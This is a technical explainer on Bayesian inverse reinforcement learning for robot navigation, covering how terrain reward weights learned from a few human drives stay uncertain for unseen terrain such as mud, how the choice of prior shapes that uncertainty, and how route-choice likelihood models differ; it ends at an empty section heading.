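# Bayesian Uncertainty over Linear Reward Weights Learned from a Few Human Demonstrations for Robot Navigation

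## Learning what terrain is worth from a few human drives

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores how good or bad each situation is, from observed behaviour. In robot navigation, the behaviour is usually a handful of drives in which a person steers the robot by remote control from one place to another. The robot records the route, and a program works out which scores for road, grass and other ground would make that route a sensible choice. The robot then uses those scores to plan its own routes, often in places where nobody has driven it. Engineers learn the scores from drives because good scores are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admit that they could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well, even though they drive competently. Bayesian IRL returns a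 probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, so a user can see how uncertain the scores remain after the drives.

A few human drives can leave the value of some terrain unknown. For example, a person might show the robot how to drive at a site with asphalt and grass but no mud, keeping to the asphalt, before the robot is sent to a site with mud. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tests this case in a simulated village. One of the methods it compares, a standard one that returns a single best-fitting set of scores, gave asphalt 0.567, mud 0.000 and grass −0.304, where higher is better. The planner therefore treated mud as better ground than grass, although the demonstrations included no mud, and the robot drove into the mud in all three test scenarios.

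### Routes, features and weights

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On a map, a state is a grid cell and an action is a move to a neighbouring cell. Solving an MDP means finding the policy (a choice of action for every state) with the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an MDP whose reward function is missing and some demonstrations, which are routes a person drove to show the robot how to behave.

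A feature is a measured property of a cell that the reward may depend on. Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2019), in *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, get their terrain features from camera images. A classifier labels each pixel, the pixels vote on the map cell they fall in, and the label with the most votes takes the cell, which yields one yes-or-no map per terrain. With the features in the order asphalt, grass, mud, a grass cell has φ(s) = (0, 1, 0). The reward of a cell is then the weighted sum

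R(s) = w·φ(s),

where the reward weights w = (w_A, w_G, w_M) give the worth of one cell of asphalt, grass and mud. A route's reward is the sum over its cells (leaving discounting aside), so it depends on the route only through its feature counts, the number of cells of each terrain that the route crosses. Two routes with the same counts get the same reward, whatever order the cells come in.

The learned weights affect the robot's motion through a costmap, a grid that assigns each cell a penalty for crossing it. *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a global planner runs a shortest-path search, such as Dijkstra's algorithm or A*, over the costmap and passes a coarse route to a local planner, which produces the motor commands. Ellis and colleagues fill the costmap by multiplying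 the terrain maps by the learned weights, so an error in the weight for mud gives every muddy cell the wrong penalty.

For example, a driver going from a gate to a shed can follow the road over 8 cells of asphalt, or cut the corner over 2 cells of asphalt and 4 of grass. The feature counts are (8, 0, 0) for the road and (2, 4, 0) for the shortcut. The driver takes the road.

### Why one drive fits many sets of weights

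If the driver took the better route by their own standards, then 8w_A ≥ 2w_A + 4w_G, which simplifies to w_G ≤ 1.5w_A. If asphalt is worth −1 per cell, since even good road takes time and fuel to cross, then grass must be worth −1.5 or less. It could be −1.6 or −60. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which route is better. And if every weight is zero, every route scores zero, so whatever the driver did counts as optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to these all-zero weights when they call recovering a person's exact weights an ill-posed problem, meaning one whose data do not single out an answer.

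More driving of the same sort does not fix this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show, for a class of problems in which the demonstrator's choices are partly random, that the reward can be recovered up to a constant by watching a demonstrator with the same reward act in sufficiently different environments. The gate and shed example illustrates why this helps. Suppose that at a second site the road takes 10 cells of asphalt, the shortcut is as before, and the driver now cuts across the grass. That choice requires 2w_A + 4w_G ≥ 10w_A, or w_G ≥ 2w_A. With the asphalt weight still at −1, the grass weight must now lie between −2 and −1.5, whereas the first site alone allowed any value from −1.5 downwards.

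The ambiguity often does no harm. The robot takes the same road from the gate to the shed under every grass weight below −1.5, so planning that trip doesn't require the exact weight. Abbeel and Ng used this idea to derive a performance guarantee. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose expected feature counts are within a small distance ε of the driver's. A policy's value is the weights multiplied by those counts, so the policy performs within ε of the driver under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones, which the algorithm may never find. However, the guarantee holds only in the environment that produced the counts. In the small example, the mud weight is always multiplied by zero, so it appears in none of the inequalities and the demonstrations don't constrain it. At a muddy site, that weight would affect the policy's value, and the robot may perform much worse than the driver.

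### Why unseen mud keeps its starting weight

A common way out of the ambiguity is maximum likelihood: choose the weights under which the demonstrated routes are most probable. This needs a model of how people pick routes, and Ziebart and colleagues supply the one that much later work uses. In their maximum entropy model a person picks a route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better routes are likelier but worse ones remain possible. A program can then improve the weights step by step, moving each one in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. That direction, the gradient, has a simple form:

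gradient = feature counts of the demonstrations − feature counts expected under the current weights.

If the driver crossed less grass and used more asphalt than the model predicts, the grass weight goes down and the asphalt weight goes up. In the small example, all weights start at zero, so the road and the shortcut each have probability ½.

| | Asphalt | Grass | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count on the demonstrated route | 8 | 0 | 0 |
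| Expected count at the starting weights | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient | +3 | −2 | 0 |

A step of one tenth of the gradient gives weights of 0.3 for asphalt, −0.2 for grass and 0 for mud. Further steps raise the asphalt weight and lower the grass weight in the same proportion, while mud stays at 0. Asphalt therefore ranks first, mud second and grass last. Ellis and colleagues got the same order in their simulated village, and they also attribute it to the gradient for mud being zero throughout training.

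Grass and mud both have a count of zero on the demonstrated route, but for different reasons. Grass is an avoided feature because the driver could have crossed it at the training site and did not, so its expected count of 2 is higher than its demonstrated count. Mud is an unseen feature. No route at the site could have crossed it, so its expected count is also zero under any weights. More drives from the gate to the shed, however many, would leave the mud weight at the value the programmer first gave it.

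Ellis and colleagues grant that a different starting weight could have kept a robot out of unseen water in a toy version of the problem, but they object that this does not settle how to treat terrain of uncertain worth in general. If every weight started at −5, the robot would avoid harmless gravel as strongly as deep mud. Penalising large weights, a common guard against reading too much into limited data, does not help either. Only the penalty would act on the mud weight, pulling it towards zero from wherever it began.

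### Keeping a distribution instead of a single answer

The trouble with the fitted 0.000 is that it looks like a finding. A robot with long experience of mud that turned out to be neither good nor bad might end up with the same number. A probability distribution over the weights can tell these two situations apart, and Bayes' rule says how to compute one from a set of demonstrations D:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D).

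The prior P(w) is the distribution over the weights before seeing the drives. The likelihood P(D | w) is the probability that a person would have driven those routes if w were the true weights. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(D), so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior P(w | D), the distribution after seeing the drives. Probability shifts from weights that make the demonstrated routes improbable to weights that make them probable, but all the weights that fit the routes remain possible.

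In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir motivate the Bayesian approach with a four-state MDP. The expert takes an action that may lead back to the same state or to either of two others. A high reward at any one of those three states would explain the choice. They conclude that IRL typically has too little information to determine a single reward function, and that a probability distribution is the proper way to represent the remaining uncertainty.

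At a site without mud, changing the mud weight w_M does not affect any route's reward, so the likelihood is the same for every value of w_M. If the prior treats w_M as independent of the other weights and gives the values −2, −1, 0 and 1 a probability of ¼ each, the posterior gives them ¼ each too. This unchanged distribution shows that the robot has learned nothing about mud, but the posterior for grass shifts towards the low values that make the driver's detour reasonable. Representing uncertainty does not by itself make the robot careful, because a planner that uses only the average mud weight, here −0.5, may still cross mud when the way round is long enough.

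### Few routes, few kinds of terrain

The demonstrations in this line of work cover few routes and few kinds of terrain. Ziebart and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their model to GPS records of about 13,000 trips that 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers made over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Wigness and colleagues have disaster response in mind, where a hurricane may have covered the roads with mud or sand and nobody can spare days to drive a robot around.

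Having few routes means that chance plays a large part, since a driver who cuts one corner carelessly shifts the estimate for grass. Abbeel and Ng give a sense of how much data a firm guarantee would take. With k features, their algorithm comes within ε of the driver's performance with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of drives is at least

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ).

For three terrains, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and a permitted shortfall of one tenth of the largest possible total reward, the bound is roughly 2,900 drives. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and Wigness and colleagues report reliable behaviour on a real vehicle from only a few drives. However, a robot trained on so few drives lacks the bound's guarantee. More drives would reduce the sampling error, but they would help with missing terrain only if some took place at a site that had it.

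The scarcity of demonstrations is also the main argument for a linear reward. Wigness and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may be too simple for some behaviours, and that methods based on Gaussian processes or deep neural networks have outperformed the original maximum entropy approach. Those methods need more examples, though, which is also why Ellis and colleagues stay with a linear model. With three terrains, a linear model has only three weights to learn. It assigns a cell of grass the same reward on a dry lawn as on a waterlogged bank, unless somebody adds a feature that separates them. But each weight belongs to a named terrain, unlike the thousands of weights in a neural network, so an engineer can interpret uncertainty about w_M as uncertainty about mud and act on it.

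### How the method came together

Much of the history of IRL concerns how to handle ambiguity about the reward. Russell posed the problem in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then used a heuristic to choose one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng stopped trying to find the true reward and aimed only for performance close to the expert's. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir kept the whole set and assigned a probability to each reward function. Ziebart and colleagues observed a year later that matching feature counts is also ambiguous, because many different mixtures of routes have the same average counts. Their exponential model picks the mixture that adds no preference beyond the counts. It also copes with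 imperfect drivers, who are a problem for methods that seek a single reward function under which the demonstration clearly beats every alternative.

Roboticists took up the Bayesian idea early. In *A Bayesian approach to imitation learning for robot navigation* (2007), Ollis, Huang and Happold estimated terrain costs from a short remote-controlled run and tried the result on two robots in independent field tests. The training run took place in terrain and conditions similar to those of the later drive, an assumption that fails when the robot meets new terrain such as mud. Wigness and colleagues, first in a 2018 conference paper and then in the longer article, applied the maximum entropy method to a ground vehicle that recognises terrain by camera, and learned a single best-fitting set of weights. Ellis and colleagues replaced that single set with a posterior over the weights. They took the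 idea of caution under uncertainty from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which starts from a reward function that a designer has already written, perhaps badly, whereas Ellis and colleagues start only from the human drives.

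## Choosing the features, the range of weights and the prior

Before the first drive, an engineer has to choose the features, the range of each weight and the prior. The reward can depend only on features on the map, and the prior has to give a probability to every combination of weights within the chosen ranges. If the drives include asphalt and grass but no mud, they can partly make up for poor choices about the first two but not about mud.

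### Building the feature maps

Wigness and colleagues build their terrain maps from pixel votes as the robot moves. Their program matches pixels to map cells by assuming the ground is flat. A cell covers more pixels when seen up close, so close views count for more when several images show the same cell. They build a separate obstacle map from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.

Wigness and colleagues wanted to teach their small robot to stay on the road but close to the grass, so that it would keep clear of larger vehicles. Yes-or-no maps can't express a preference like this, so they add blurred copies of the maps. Blurring spreads the value of a grass cell over its neighbours within a chosen radius, so a road cell near the grass scores higher on the blurred grass map than one in the middle of the road. A positive weight on that map rewards driving along the edge. At one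 test site the robot left the road, and Wigness and colleagues suspect this happened because the roadway was narrow and grass was scarce.

This behaviour uses ten weights, for three plain maps (obstacle, road and grass), six blurred ones and a constant feature that has the same value in every cell. A negative weight on the constant lowers every cell's reward equally, which discourages long routes over any ground. But if the constant is 1 and every cell has exactly one terrain label, raising all the terrain weights by 1 and lowering the constant's weight by 1 leaves every cell's reward unchanged, so the two sets of weights fit any demonstration equally well.

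### When a hazard has no feature of its own

The posterior can include a mud weight only if the map has a mud feature, and Ellis and colleagues list this requirement among the limits of their method. Suppose the classifier can label only asphalt and grass. If it labels wet mud as asphalt, the muddy cell gets the asphalt weight. The demonstrations have left little uncertainty about that weight, so the robot is wrong about the mud with high confidence. If the program leaves the cell unlabelled, all its features are zero, and so is its reward under every set of weights. With asphalt at −1 and grass at −1.6, the muddy cell would then have the highest reward on the map. The posterior doesn't reveal either error, because it measures uncertainty about the weights and the errors are in the features.

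One safeguard is to give unlabelled cells an "unknown" feature with a pessimistic prior. The planner that Wigness and colleagues use for comparison similarly penalises unknown cells. A person who knows about a hazard can also map it by hand. In one experiment, Wigness and colleagues imitated a site with explosive devices, which the robot's terrain and obstacle maps do not show. They marked circles with radii of 2 to 3 metres as an "avoidance" feature and recorded 12 drives that kept to the road edge and detoured around the circles. The program then learned a weight for this feature as it would for any terrain.

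Newer perception systems make it easier to add a feature. *OVerSeeC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) takes the list of terrain classes from the user's request, such as "go over the trail, but avoid the puddle", and uses a segmentation model that accepts free text to search for those classes in a satellite image. It can therefore map puddles without anyone retraining a classifier for the task. Someone still has to think of including puddles, though, and if no demonstration drive passed near one, the new weight is as uncertain as the mud weight.

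### The grid of weights and its range

Ellis and colleagues restrict each weight to a finite set of values W. With D features, there are |W|^D possible weight vectors, where |W| is the number of values in the set. With their set {−2, −1, 0, 1} and three terrains, there are 4³ = 64 vectors, few enough to evaluate one by one. They advise using at least as many values as features, so that every feature can have a different weight.

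Following that advice quickly increases the computation required. With four possible values per weight, ten terrains give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 weight vectors, as do the ten features of the road-edge behaviour. With ten values per weight, there are ten billion. Training time grows with both the number of vectors and the size of the map, which is partly why Ellis and colleagues accept a coarse grid. Sampling weights from a continuous range avoids enumerating every vector but adds other computation.

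The lowest value in W limits how bad the robot can believe any terrain to be. With {−2, −1, 0, 1}, if grass is at −1, mud can be at most twice as bad. Ellis and colleagues give "water is 10 times worse than grass" as an example of a preference that needs a larger or unevenly spaced set. An even grid from −10 to 1 has 12 values and gives 1,728 vectors for three terrains. The uneven grid {−10, −2, −1, 1} gives only 64, the same as the original set, and can place grass at −1 and mud at −10, but it has no values between −10 and −2. If asphalt is at −1, a robot that assumes mud has the lowest weight will cross up to 8 cells of asphalt to avoid four cells of mud when that weight is −2, and up to 40 when it is −10.

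The range also affects the estimated grass weight, even though the driver showed a preference about grass. In the gate and shed example, with asphalt at −1, every grass weight below −1.5 explains the drive along the road equally well if the driver always takes the better route. With a uniform prior, the average grass weight after the drive is −1.75 if the range ends at −2, but −5.75 if it ends at −10. An estimate at the end of its range is therefore suspect, because it may depend on where the range stops. Ellis and colleagues obtained an asphalt weight of 1.000, the top of their grid, and a wider grid might well have given a larger weight.

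### Priors that treat all terrains alike

Ramachandran and Amir discuss several families of prior for the reward of a single state, and the same formulas work for the weight of a terrain. When they have no other information, they treat the rewards as independent draws from one distribution.

The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which gives each vector on the grid the probability 1/|W|^D. On a continuous range from −R_max to R_max, each weight has the density 1/(2R_max). Ramachandran and Amir recommend this prior for someone with no view about the rewards. For those who don't want to choose R_max, they also allow a prior equal to 1 for every real number. This prior has an infinite total, so it is usable only if the drives constrain each weight enough to make the posterior's total finite. The drives don't constrain the weight of unseen mud, which would therefore have no average and no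 definite probability of being below −10. A bounded uniform prior avoids this problem, but it still builds in an assumption about mud, because the average mud weight is the midpoint of the range. That is −0.5 on the grid from −2 to 1 and −4.5 on the grid from −10 to 1.

Ellis and colleagues modify the uniform prior by excluding vectors whose weights are all equal:

P(w) = 0 if w_A = w_G = w_M, and 1/(|W|^D − |W|) otherwise.

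The prior excludes the four of the 64 vectors whose weights are all equal and gives each of the other 60 a probability of 1/60. The stated reason is that equal weights make any set of drives look equally good. This is true when all the weights are zero, but otherwise only if every route has the same number of cells. With weights of −1 everywhere, the 6-cell shortcut to the shed scores higher than the 8-cell road. That vector describes a driver who cares only about distance, and the drive along the road is already evidence against it.

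The exclusion also lowers the average mud weight, even when the drives contain no mud. Suppose the drives fix the asphalt weight at 1 and leave the grass weight undetermined. Of the 16 combinations of grass and mud weights, the prior excludes only the one with both at 1. Mud then has weight 1 in 3 of the remaining 15 combinations and each of its other values in 4, so its average falls from −0.5 to −0.6. Ellis and colleagues report −0.687 under this prior. Their drives contained no mud, so the departure from −0.5 must come from the prior.

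In many problems most states have negligible rewards. For these Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or a Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero:

Gaussian: P(w) = exp(−w²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Laplace: P(w) = exp(−|w|/σ) / (2σ)

The parameter σ sets the spread. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. With σ = 1, the probability of a weight below −5 is about 3 in 10 million under the Gaussian and 3 in 1,000 under the Laplace. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under the Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses a Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, for linear reward weights. It places this Gaussian inside a Dirichlet process, which lets different demonstrators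 have different weights. The Dirichlet process is different from the Dirichlet prior discussed below.

The Beta prior puts most of its probability at the two ends of the range. If u is the position of a weight within its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the density is

P(u) = 1 / (π√(u(1 − u))).

Ramachandran and Amir propose it for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards and most others have low ones. It could also suit mud, which may be firm enough to drive on or soft enough to trap a robot. (The formulas above include the constants that make each density total 1. The Laplace and Beta formulas in their paper do not, which is harmless there because their algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities.)

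### What each prior implies for unseen mud

With an independent prior, the drives don't change the robot's belief about the mud weight, so that belief comes entirely from the prior. The table shows it for each prior on the grid from −2 to 1, calculated with σ = 1 for the Gaussian and Laplace priors and by splitting the range into four equal parts for the Beta prior.

| Prior | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Average |
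|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Laplace | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Beta | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.50 |

The probability that mud has the worst possible weight ranges from 6% to 33%, even though the drives are identical. The Gaussian and Laplace priors also recreate much of the problem with the fitted weight of 0.000. They put mud's average weight near zero, so a planner that uses averages will prefer mud to grass once the drives have pushed grass's weight below mud's. Ramachandran and Amir's argument that most rewards are negligible is reasonable for a large map on which few places matter, but not for a terrain that might disable the robot.

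Choosing the prior for an unseen feature is therefore a safety decision, and somebody who knows the vehicle should make it. If the range of weights allows it, moving the centre of a Gaussian prior from 0 to −2, with σ still at 1, gives a probability of about 98% that mud is worse than neutral. The vehicle will then take longer detours around mud that is harmless. The heaviness of the lower tail can also matter if the planner chooses routes by their worst cases.

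### Ranking the terrains

An engineer often knows that mud is probably worse than grass without knowing by how much. Ellis and colleagues express this kind of knowledge with a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1:

P(w) = w_A^(α_A − 1) × w_G^(α_G − 1) × w_M^(α_M − 1) / B(α).

Here B(α) is a normalising constant. The engineer picks one α above 1 for each terrain, with a larger α for a better terrain. With α = (4, 3, 2) for asphalt, grass and mud, the average shares are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

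Reward weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so Ellis and colleagues first convert them into shares with the softmax function. This function divides each exp(w_i) by the sum of the exponentials of all the weights. The weights (1, 0, −1) become (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). With the α values above, the prior makes these weights about 2.7 times as probable as the same weights with grass and mud swapped.

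Softmax preserves the order of the terrain weights but discards their overall level. The weights (0, −1, −2) give the same shares as (1, 0, −1), and the 64 vectors on the grid give only 37 distinct sets of shares. The level affects how strongly a driver prefers one route, since the road to the shed beats the shortcut by 6 under (1, 0, −1) and by 4 under (0, −1, −2), yet the prior can't favour either vector. Softmax also doesn't preserve the ratios between weights. Grass at −1 and mud at −10 get shares in a ratio of about 8,100 to 1, whereas −0.1 and −1, which also differ by a factor of ten, give about 2.5 to 1.

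The prior can also compromise safety because it assigns low density to extremely bad weights, even for the lowest-ranked terrain. Every α is above 1, so the density falls to zero as any share approaches zero. With α = (4, 3, 2), the vector (1, 0, −10) is about 4,600 times less probable than (1, 0, −1). The prior therefore nearly excludes the disastrous case, although an engineer who ranks mud last might think it is cautious. Setting α for mud only slightly above 1 weakens the effect.

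The prior can also include knowledge of how terrains resemble each other. In simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir related the rewards of neighbouring situations with an Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets. It did significantly better than uniform and Gaussian priors. For terrains, suppose the grass and mud weights have a joint Gaussian prior with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.6. If the drives give evidence only about grass and lower its average weight by 1, the average mud weight falls by 0.6. The change in the mud weight depends on the assumption that different kinds of soft ground are similar.

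### Priors from language and vision models

Costmaps once used hand-written tables that assigned a cost to each terrain class, as *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) recounts. Such a table is in effect a prior with zero variance. Language models and vision-language models can now supply similar common-sense judgements for far more classes than an engineer would want to rate by hand.

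Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, combine such judgements with demonstrations by Bayes' rule. Their setting is a robot arm that carries objects across a table. ChatGPT rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe), and these ratings supply the prior probability that a pair is safe. The likelihood comes from seven short videos in which a person moved objects around other objects. A small neural network learned from them how close the person let each pair come. Multiplying the two gives a safety score for a pair at a given distance:

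score = P(distance below d | safe, pair) × P(safe | pair).

The videos never show the person doing anything dangerous, just as a careful driver never shows the robot what happens in mud. They also cover very few pairs, so the rest depend mostly on the language model's ratings.

Chen and colleagues compared the result with human judgement. In two scenes, the system had to pick the least and the most risky of five filmed movements. All four of its picks matched those of 17 people, though this is a small test. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 gave inconsistent answers when asked directly. In 16 robot experiments, 14 raters gave the system's movements the top rating 134 times out of 224, against 62 for a human operator and 13 and 14 for two learned control policies. That comparison doesn't isolate the prior's effect, because the system also planned movements differently from the two policies. Chen and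 colleagues didn't test navigation, and their prior is one probability per pair of objects, whereas robot navigation needs a distribution over reward weights.

In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 images made from LiDAR data and the name of the vehicle, a Clearpath Warthog, and asked the model to score the expected power consumption, vibration and wheel slip on the ground ahead. When they compared the scores with measurements from the real vehicle, a straight-line fit accounted for 74% of the variation in power, 67% in vibration and 57% in wheel slip. An engineer could use such figures to set the width of a prior as well as its centre. If the relation is linear with Gaussian errors, knowing the score cuts the standard deviation to about half for power (√0.26 ≈ 0.51) but only to about two thirds for slip (√0.43 ≈ 0.66), which is probably what matters most in mud. The measurements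 also come only from ground the Warthog drove over, so they give little information about ground that would have stopped it.

Asking a language model only to rank terrains is less demanding. Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, had one write 307 comparisons of terrain descriptions and trained an estimator on them. On a set of outdoor images, at the middle of three tolerances for calling two places equal, the estimator disagreed with human comparisons 26.3% of the time. Increasing the number of language-model comparisons to more than 27,000 did not help, and disagreement was 29.3%. Training the 307-comparison estimator further on nearly 20,000 human comparisons reduced disagreement to 12.3%. The same training without the language prior reached 12.8%, so the prior made little difference with that many labels, though it helped more when labels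 were few. One of the learned terrain categories, whose closest description was "ditch", received a high score for ease of driving. As Schwaiger and colleagues acknowledge, even a correct ranking does not show how much worse one terrain is than another. It could guide the order of the α values in a Dirichlet prior, but it can't determine whether the weight for mud should be −2 or −10.

People disagree about these ratings too. In *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation*, Germann, Mints and Neubert (2025) found that human annotators agreed only partly and that vision-language models made inconsistent predictions. They tested models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be more consistent. But they also point to a lack of standard rating criteria, which a better model would not fix. Ratings also depend on the robot, since ground that is easy for a Warthog may trap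 a small wheeled one.

A language model can also identify the right features and still get the reward wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for a simulated walking task using forward speed, upright posture and torso height. All three matter, but it combined them in a way that rewarded not walking. Training had to correct this error first and was slower than with a simple hand-made prior. On a set of robot-arm tasks, however, the language model's reward was the best of the three priors tested. If mud never appears in the drives, they cannot correct a similar error about it.

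The most damaging error is a prior probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence can raise. Chen and colleagues had this problem when a pair of objects whose prior probability of safety was 0 stayed unsafe at any distance, so they changed the formula to make that probability rise as the objects move apart. For terrain weights, a simple protection is to mix the language model's prior with a uniform one. With 90% of the former and 10% of a uniform prior on four values, every mud weight has a prior probability of at least 0.025. Even if the language model puts all its probability on mud being harmless, later drives at a muddy site can still make a weight of −2 likely.

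## Linking a demonstrated route to the weights

Computing the likelihood P(D | w) requires a model of how the driver chooses. Some models describe a choice among moves and others a choice among whole routes, so they differ in which alternatives count as rejected by the driver.

Two routes of equal length make the models easy to compare. Route A crosses 6 cells of asphalt, and route B crosses 4 of asphalt and 2 of grass. The site has no mud. A driver takes route A three times. Each weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1, and the prior is uniform over the 64 weight vectors. The figures for this example are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

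### Scoring one move at a time

Ramachandran and Amir break a drive into single moves. If the driver is in cell s, the probability of move a is

P(a | s, w) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the moves available in s. Q*(s, a) is the total reward the driver would collect by making move a now and the best possible moves afterwards. The parameter α expresses confidence in the driver's ability to pick good moves, and has nothing to do with the α values of the Dirichlet prior.

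Suppose routes A and B part at a single fork and every other cell offers only one way forward. The forced moves have probability 1 under any weights, so only the fork matters. There Q* is 6w_A for route A and 4w_A + 2w_G for route B, which gives

P(A | w) = exp(6αw_A) / (exp(6αw_A) + exp(4αw_A + 2αw_G)) = σ(2α(w_A − w_G)).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at x = 0. If asphalt and grass are equally good, the driver is equally likely to take either route.

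The likelihood of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of its moves. This holds only if the driver follows a fixed policy, so that a choice in one cell doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the driver is trying to maximise the total reward and is not exploring. A person who is still learning the controls, or who starts avoiding grass after a wheel slips, violates these assumptions.

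### Scoring whole routes

The maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues treats the whole route as one choice. With a rationality parameter β added, it reads

P(ξ | w) = exp(βw·φ(ξ)) / Z(βw), where Z(βw) = Σ exp(βw·φ(ξ′)).

φ(ξ) is the vector of feature counts of route ξ, and the sum runs over every route the driver could have taken. At β = 0 all routes are equally likely. The larger β is, the more reliably the driver picks the better route. Ellis and colleagues treat the drives as independent draws from the same distribution, so the likelihood of several drives is the product of their separate probabilities.

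With α = β, this model gives the same answer for routes A and B as scoring one move at a time, because there is only one fork. The two models differ when there are further forks. For example, if one route goes left, two go right and split later, and all three are equally good, scoring by moves gives the left route a probability of ½ and each right-hand route ¼. Scoring by whole routes gives all three a probability of ⅓, so the driver goes right two times out of three only because more routes go that way.

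### Scoring against a sample of routes

On a real map the sum in Z has far too many terms to write out. One way round this is to compare the demonstrated route with k routes that a program has generated:

P(ξ | w) ≈ exp(βw·φ(ξ)) / (exp(βw·φ(ξ)) + exp(βw·φ(ξ₁)) + … + exp(βw·φ(ξₖ))).

The program can produce these routes by planning with its current estimate of the weights, so the routes become more like the driver's as the estimate improves. This works even on large or continuous maps, where the program can't list every route.

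The likelihood then depends on which routes are sampled. If the sample contains only route B, the likelihood is again σ(2β(w_A − w_G)). If route B appears three times, route A has a probability of ¼ when the terrains are equally good, so the same drive counts as stronger evidence against grass. If every sampled route crosses 6 cells of asphalt and no grass, the likelihood is the same for all weights, and the drive provides no evidence about grass.

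In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on a seven-joint robot arm. Twelve people showed the arm how to carry a mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. The researchers then computed the posterior using ten different samples of routes at each of five sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000. For a single demonstration of the laptop task, the maximum entropy model gave less consistent posteriors than their alternative with samples of up to 100 routes, but they found no significant difference at 300 or 1,000. An engineer can run the same check by recomputing the posterior with a fresh sample.

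Each route's score should be its reward. Summing the Q-values of its moves instead would count the first cell of a six-cell route once and the last cell six times, so two grass cells would count as 3 at the start of route B and as 11 at the end.

### The posterior after three drives

With β = 1, the likelihood of three drives along route A is σ(2(w_A − w_G))³, which depends only on the difference between the two weights. Several pairs of weights share each difference, and the prior makes all pairs equally probable. The posterior probability of a difference is therefore its likelihood times its number of pairs, divided by 5.44, the sum of these products over all differences.

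| w_A − w_G | P(A), one drive | Likelihood, three drives | Pairs of weights | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 2 | 0.348 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.683 | 3 | 0.377 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.092 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.001 |
| −2 or −3 | below 0.02 | below 0.001 | 3 | below 0.001 |

The probability that grass is worse than asphalt has risen from 37.5% under the prior to 91%. Each terrain also has its own distribution, called a marginal, which gives each possible weight the total probability of all the vectors that assign that weight to the terrain.

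| | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Mean | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.505 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Grass | 0.505 | 0.323 | 0.149 | 0.023 | −1.31 | 0.78 |
| Mud | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

The normalised entropy is −Σ p log₂ p divided by log₂ 4, its largest possible value with four weights. Mud's entropy stays at 1 because its weight doesn't appear in the likelihood. Grass's entropy has only fallen to 0.78, so its weight is still quite uncertain after three drives, although its rank below asphalt is fairly clear.

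The drives don't show that asphalt has a positive reward, because the weight pairs (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −2) for asphalt and grass all have the same posterior probability, 0.126. Asphalt's mean rises because the likelihood is higher when the two weights are further apart, and on this grid a large difference requires asphalt near the top and grass near the bottom. Mud also has a higher mean than grass, just as it had a higher weight in the single best-fitting set.

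### What the normalising constant does

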